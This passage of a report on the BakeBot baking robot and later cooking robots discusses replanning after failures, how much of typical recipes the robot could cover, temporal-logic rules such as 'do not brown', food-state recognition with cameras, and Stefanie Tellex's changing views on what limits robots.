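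The two sets of runs also differed in other ways. The fixed-sequence version was still changing during its trials, as failures led to new code. The replanning version came later and used almost the same movement code, so it benefited from those repairs. Restarts may have counted differently. A full restart ended a run of the old version, but the new version could resume where it had stopped, and Bollini does not report how many restarts the five runs needed.

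The individual recoveries are better evidence. When the new version grasped the ball of batter by mistake, the grasp counted as a success, but the next step failed. The software had recorded the batter as the object in the gripper, so it treated the surrounding bowl as an obstacle and could not lift the arm. After this failure, it estimated the state again, found that the gripper was empty, planned another grasp of the bowl and continued. The old version had no prepared response to this error.

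The new version could also restart with a bowl held over the mixing bowl and pour it, while the old one had to begin again with the bowl on the table. This caused some new bugs, because a plan that started halfway through could skip the step that set a variable needed later. Even so, Bollini found the new version easier to extend, because a programmer had to describe what each movement required and achieved but no longer had to connect every possible failure to a response by hand.

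Replanning made the motion planner's crashes less disruptive, though it did not prevent them. It also helped with physical mistakes when the robot could detect them.

### Cooking robots in 2026

Robots now cook more complicated dishes, and much faster. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, December 2026) describes a video in which a humanoid robot makes a burger and cleans up afterwards in one continuous take, shown at four times normal speed. The video shows only one successful take, so it is not evidence of how often the robot fails.

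Repeated trials are more informative. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that made milk tea in 13 steps, including adding toppings, pouring milk and tea, closing the lid and inserting a straw. A successful attempt took about three minutes. The robot completed 5 of 10 attempts, and 7 of 10 when the software used extra computation to compare possible next steps. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

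The milk-tea robot finished 5 of 10 drinks. If its failures had been spread evenly across the steps, that would correspond to a success rate of about 95% per step, close to BakeBot's 94% per subtask. The comparison is loose, because BakeBot's subtasks were much longer and people helped with small faults. The milk-tea failures were also concentrated at the end, when the robot had to attach the lid or insert the straw, and it completed more than 91% of the task on average.

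Simulated kitchens show a similar gap between single movements and some longer tasks. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), a robot model succeeded in 78% of attempts at short tasks such as closing a fridge or opening a drawer, but only 22% at preparing coffee and 16% at searing meat. Length was not the only factor, since the model succeeded in 90% of attempts at scrubbing a cutting board, which is also a longer task.

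Better language understanding does not by itself let a robot recover from physical mistakes. In their language-model planner, Takebayashi and colleagues assumed that every permitted action would succeed. They left failed grasps and errors in locating objects to future work, although BakeBot could already replan after some of these failures.

Newer robots also have trouble with steps that leave no visible result, as BakeBot did with mixing. Cai and colleagues' robot had to add salt while cooking tomatoes and eggs, a 22-step task that took about ten minutes. Salt barely changes how the food looks, so versions that relied on the current camera image tended to add it repeatedly or forget it. The full system avoided this by keeping a written record of completed steps, although such a record can't show whether the dish is salty enough. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) used a similar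 record, combined with a short visual memory, for tasks of up to fifteen minutes, such as making a grilled cheese sandwich.

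## Which recipe instructions the robot could not carry out or check

BakeBot made only two recipes, and both needed little more than pouring, mixing and baking. To estimate how much other cooking its five actions would cover, Bollini and colleagues compared them with a recorded cooking session, ten cookbook recipes and their own collection of baking recipes. They did not run the robot for this comparison.

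### Three counts of coverage

The recording came from Carnegie Mellon University's Multimodal Activity Database and shows a person making brownies, with labels for the person's actions. Starting with premeasured ingredients made 67% of those actions unnecessary. BakeBot supported 79% of the rest, or about 26% of all the person's actions. The remaining actions it did not support were greasing the pan and cracking eggs.

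The ten recipes came from the American cookbook *Joy of Cooking* and ranged from salsa fresca and carrot cake to Belgian beef stew and a whole roast salmon. BakeBot supported 67% of their 120 instructions. It did not support the other 40 or so, an average of about four per recipe. Bollini and colleagues expected the supported share to rise considerably if the robot could use a stove and wait for events such as boiling.

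BakeBot supported 76% of the sentences in the researchers' own collection. It did not support the other 101, so the collection had about 420 sentences in total. Of the unsupported sentences, 24 told the cook to let the food cool before taking it out of the pan, 17 were about greasing, and 8 were descriptive statements or friendly notes such as "Enjoy!" Bollini and colleagues do not describe the other 52. Supporting the cooling and greasing sentences would have raised coverage to about 86%.

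The percentages are hard to compare because the units differ. A recording includes work that recipes usually leave unstated, such as fetching and measuring, while one sentence of a recipe can contain several actions. The brownie session is also a single recording of one dish.

A step counted as "supported" if BakeBot had an action for it, even if the software might not choose that action or the robot might fail to carry it out. In the language test, the software found exactly the right actions for only 49% of sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that the actions did not always work reliably on the real robot. The cookbook count must also have included steps that BakeBot's equipment could not handle, since it had one mixing bowl, a nine-inch pie pan and a toaster oven too small for a whole salmon.

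### Missing skills

The simplest problem was that the robot could not make some of the movements that recipes required. Bollini and colleagues thought greasing a pan was feasible, because the controller that pressed the spatula against the bowl could also have rubbed a paper towel with shortening over the pan. They thought the PR2 could neither handle nor perceive eggs well enough to crack them.

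The program can easily recognise a missing skill, because the instruction matches nothing on its list of actions, and it can leave that job to someone else. Other instructions matched an action on the list but required more than that action could do.

### Conditions and prohibitions

Cooks often end a step when the food reaches a certain condition. Onions may have to cook until translucent, and a scone recipe calls for cutting in cold butter "until the size of small peas". Bollini and colleagues note that many recipes in both collections need this kind of feedback.

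BakeBot's plan was an ordered list of actions, each of which ended when its movements were complete or a set time had passed. An instruction like "cook the onions until translucent" did not fit such a plan, because the time it takes depends on the onions and can't be set in advance, and the robot's model of the kitchen did not record the condition of ingredients. The closest thing to such a condition was a predicate called "cooked", which the planner used for baking. In Bollini's design, a "wait" step made this predicate true once enough time had passed, and the robot did not look at the cookies to check whether they were done.

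A list of actions also cannot express a prohibition. A robot can obey "do not stir" if its plan contains no stirring, but the plan does not record the rule, so a later change could break it. The robot cannot obey "do not brown" by leaving out an action, because browning results from baking, which the recipe requires. It has to bake the food and stop before the food browns.

BakeBot ignored the warning "Do not brown; do not over bake". Bollini and colleagues explain that detecting the colour of overcooked cookies through an oven door was an unsolved problem. The language model would also have had trouble with the warning because it treated a sentence as a collection of separate words, so "bake" could count as evidence for baking even after "do not".

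In the coverage count, the researchers grouped "Do not overbake" with "Enjoy!", which understates the warning's importance. The software's plan for Afghan Biscuits lengthened the baking time from about 15 minutes to 20, the kind of error the warning is meant to prevent.

### Substitutions

BakeBot sometimes replaced an instruction with a similar action it could do, such as scraping the batter out once instead of spooning it. The spatula also pressed the batter flat, which Bollini counts as an advantage.

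One large cookie is still edible, but it has a different shape and probably needs a different baking time from the spoonfuls in the recipe. The plan did not record the change, so the robot could not adjust the time or tell anyone. The researchers did not count substitutions separately, and the line about spoonfuls could count as supported if "scrape" was an acceptable match.

Substitution also affects what the 49% in the language test means. The researchers' labels used only actions the robot had, so the test measured whether the software chose the expected robot actions, which could differ from what the recipe asked for. For the sentence about forming small balls and flattening them, the researchers describe the error as missing ingredients and do not mention the balls.

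### What the robot left to people

When a plan contained an unsupported instruction, the robot asked a person to carry it out, using the plan's wording. Bollini gives the example "I need help executing an unsupported instruction: (cut cookie-sheet)". A person asked to chop walnuts might therefore have had to check the recipe to see how finely to chop them.

The program counted the step as a success as soon as the person pressed ENTER. This let BakeBot continue with recipes it could not complete alone. But the program did not check the result, so it would have continued even if the person had pressed the key too early or misunderstood the request.

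Neither account explains how an instruction such as "cut" got into the plan when the language system chose among only five actions. The researchers may have added other actions that the robot had no movements for, or someone may have written the instruction by hand. It is therefore unclear from these accounts how often the software would have recognised an unsupported sentence and asked for help, instead of wrongly matching it to one of the five actions.

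People did the preheating, so the robot performed only four of the five cooking actions. If most of the 60 recipes contained a preheating sentence, and the researchers counted those sentences as supported, preheating could account for nearly a fifth of the roughly 320 supported sentences.

The program also removed any pouring step whose ingredient was already in the mixing bowl, along with the attached mixing step. In the Chocolate Afghans runs, the butter was in the bowl from the start, so "Soften butter" would have left the robot with nothing to do, and whether the butter was soft depended on the person who put it there.

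BakeBot could also have used its pauses for help to ask people to judge the food. It asked them only to perform actions, but a question such as "Are the onions translucent?" would have dealt with some conditions that its sensors could not detect. Tellex had already worked on robots that learned from what people told them. In Brown University's profile, she describes a system in which a person gives a robot a guided tour and explains in plain English where things are. This produced a more accurate model of the building than the robot could make from its sensors alone.

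Her group later worked on another response to failed steps. Brown University's publication list includes *CAPE* (2024), by Sundara Raman, Cohen and colleagues, which uses a language model to suggest corrective actions when a step's preconditions are not met. This could reduce interruptions, but the robot would still have to detect the problem.

### Goals and prohibitions in temporal logic

The temporal logic that Tellex's group adopted for navigation commands can also express conditions and prohibitions. In its formulas, F means something must eventually happen, G means something must always hold, and U means one thing must hold until another does. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and".

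Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, describe how Lang2LTL produces these formulas. For a command to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank, the system produces:

F(A) ∧ (¬A U B)

Here A means being at the store and B means being at the bank. The robot must go to the store at some point, but only after it has been to the bank.

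Lang2LTL first finds the phrases that refer to places, then matches them to landmarks on a map and replaces them with letters. A language model then translates the resulting sentence, such as "Go to A, but only after visiting B", without needing the place names. Lang2LTL found the phrases with 98% accuracy and matched them to landmarks equally well. Its complete translations were less accurate, with 49% and 78% correct on two sets of commands from earlier projects that it had not trained on.

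The same notation would suit recipes, although Liu and colleagues tested only navigation. These translations are illustrations:

| Recipe wording | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cook until translucent | cook U translucent | keep cooking at least until the onions are translucent, which must happen eventually |
| do not brown | G ¬brown | the cookies must never be brown |
| add the egg once the butter has melted | F(egg) ∧ (¬egg U melted) | add the egg at some point, but not before the butter has melted |

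The formula for the onions includes their condition, which BakeBot's plan could not represent. But it does not tell the robot to stop cooking when they become translucent, so a complete translation would need another clause.

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, applied temporal logic to prohibitions. They argue that researchers have put much more effort into teaching robots what to do than what not to do. In their system, a person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into formulas, and someone who knows the notation checks the result. A monitor then tracks the robot's planned actions. If the next action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and sends the language model an explanation so that the model can choose another action.

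In one example, the instruction is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", but the printed formula says "freezer". The system's vocabulary may have had no separate word for a fridge, but the human checker needs to catch differences like this.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with five rules each, and used it on a real robot. They report that it strictly followed the rules. In the simulated tests, however, the monitor got the locations and states of objects directly from the simulator. It is guaranteed to detect every violation in advance only if it has perfect information about what is true and what each action will do.

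The monitor prevents violations by blocking actions. This can stop the robot from picking up a pie too early, but not from overbaking cookies, which brown while the robot does nothing. To enforce "do not brown", the system would have to treat waiting another minute as an action, predict its effect on the cookies, and then choose to take them out.

### Recognising the state of food

Temporal logic can express "until the butter has melted", but the robot still has to tell when that happens. Bollini and colleagues thought better sensing would improve BakeBot more than additional movements. For onions, they suggested a camera to detect the change in colour, or a thermal camera to measure temperature.

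Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition*, took the camera approach, also with a PR2. Their system uses GPT-4 to translate a recipe into ten kinds of cooking step, several of which include the desired state of the food. For example, "heat to melt" becomes heat(butter, melt). A planning program then adds movements that the recipe leaves out, such as picking up a bowl or fetching water.

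To teach the robot to recognise a change, a person marks the moment it happens in a recording. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, converts each image into a set of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to separate the images before the mark from those after it. During cooking, the classifier examines ten images a second, and the step ends the first time it classifies one as "after".

The researchers trained classifiers for three changes on either one or three recordings, and tested each on one further recording:

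| Change | Error after one training recording | Error after three |
|---|---|---|
| butter melting | 10.5 seconds early | 3.8 seconds late |
| water boiling | 0.2 seconds late | 1.1 seconds early |
| egg cooking | 6.7 seconds early | 6.7 seconds early |

These figures give only a rough idea of the accuracy, because there was only one test recording for each change. The method ends the step at the first image classified as "after", so one wrong classification can end the step too early. Requiring several "after" images in a row would be safer but would add a short delay.

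The robot fried an egg in butter and boiled and sautéed broccoli, following recipes that were not among its examples. Kanazawa and colleagues ate both dishes and found them tasty. While cooking the broccoli, the robot seems to have decided that the butter had melted before it fully had. It decided almost immediately that the egg was cooked, because the pan was hot and the egg had been cooking while the robot put down the bowl.

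This system could act on conditions that BakeBot had to replace with fixed times, but it shared many of BakeBot's other limits. The researchers wrote the two new recipes to fit the available steps, a person created the robot's movements in advance, and the eggs came already cracked. Each new change in the food would also need its own recordings.

The classifier was also designed to recognise a desired state, but "do not brown" requires the robot to act before an unwanted state occurs. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that future robots could use smell and temperature to detect burning, and touch to tell whether food has become soft.

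### Tellex's changing view of the bottleneck

Around 2013, Tellex saw communication as the main problem in robotics. According to the Brown University profile, she did not think physical ability was holding robots back, since they could already do household tasks, build cars and explore Mars. But operating them usually required a roboticist, and she wanted untrained people to be able to tell them what to do.

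The BakeBot paper, which she had co-written shortly before, only partly fits this view. The language system made many mistakes, but Bollini and colleagues write that the robot's physical and perceptual capabilities also limited which instructions the software could handle. The robot could not see the cookies, so a better understanding of "do not brown" would not have helped it.

In a later interview with the AI Institute, now the RAI Institute, Tellex said that large language and vision models are powerful, but the problem is that "robots can't do very much". She hoped to give a robot a thousand skills instead of five or ten. BakeBot had five cooking actions.

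She changed her mind about which software robots lack, but hardware is not the main problem in either of her views. In the interview she points out that people can remotely operate robots to do tasks that the robots cannot yet do by themselves. This suggests that the machines are often physically capable but lack the software to control their movements.

In a 2026 book chapter, Tellex and David Watkins argue that language models are not truly intelligent despite their fluency, and reject Turing's idea that a conversation in text is a sufficient test of intelligence, according to a summary on her laboratory's website (Brown University, *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, 2026). A notice about their blog calls robotics "the grand challenge of AI" (Brown University, *Substack*).

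Tellex also uses language models to develop robot software. *The First Hit is Free*, a May post by Tellex and Watkins (2026), describes how Tellex used Anthropic's Claude to update an old program for an AIBO robot dog. Claude tried to fix the source code, but Tellex knew the fault was in a configuration file and had to redirect Claude several times. The work still went much faster than it would have without Claude. She also asked Claude to suggest new research based on her laboratory's recent papers, and thought its ideas were terrible.
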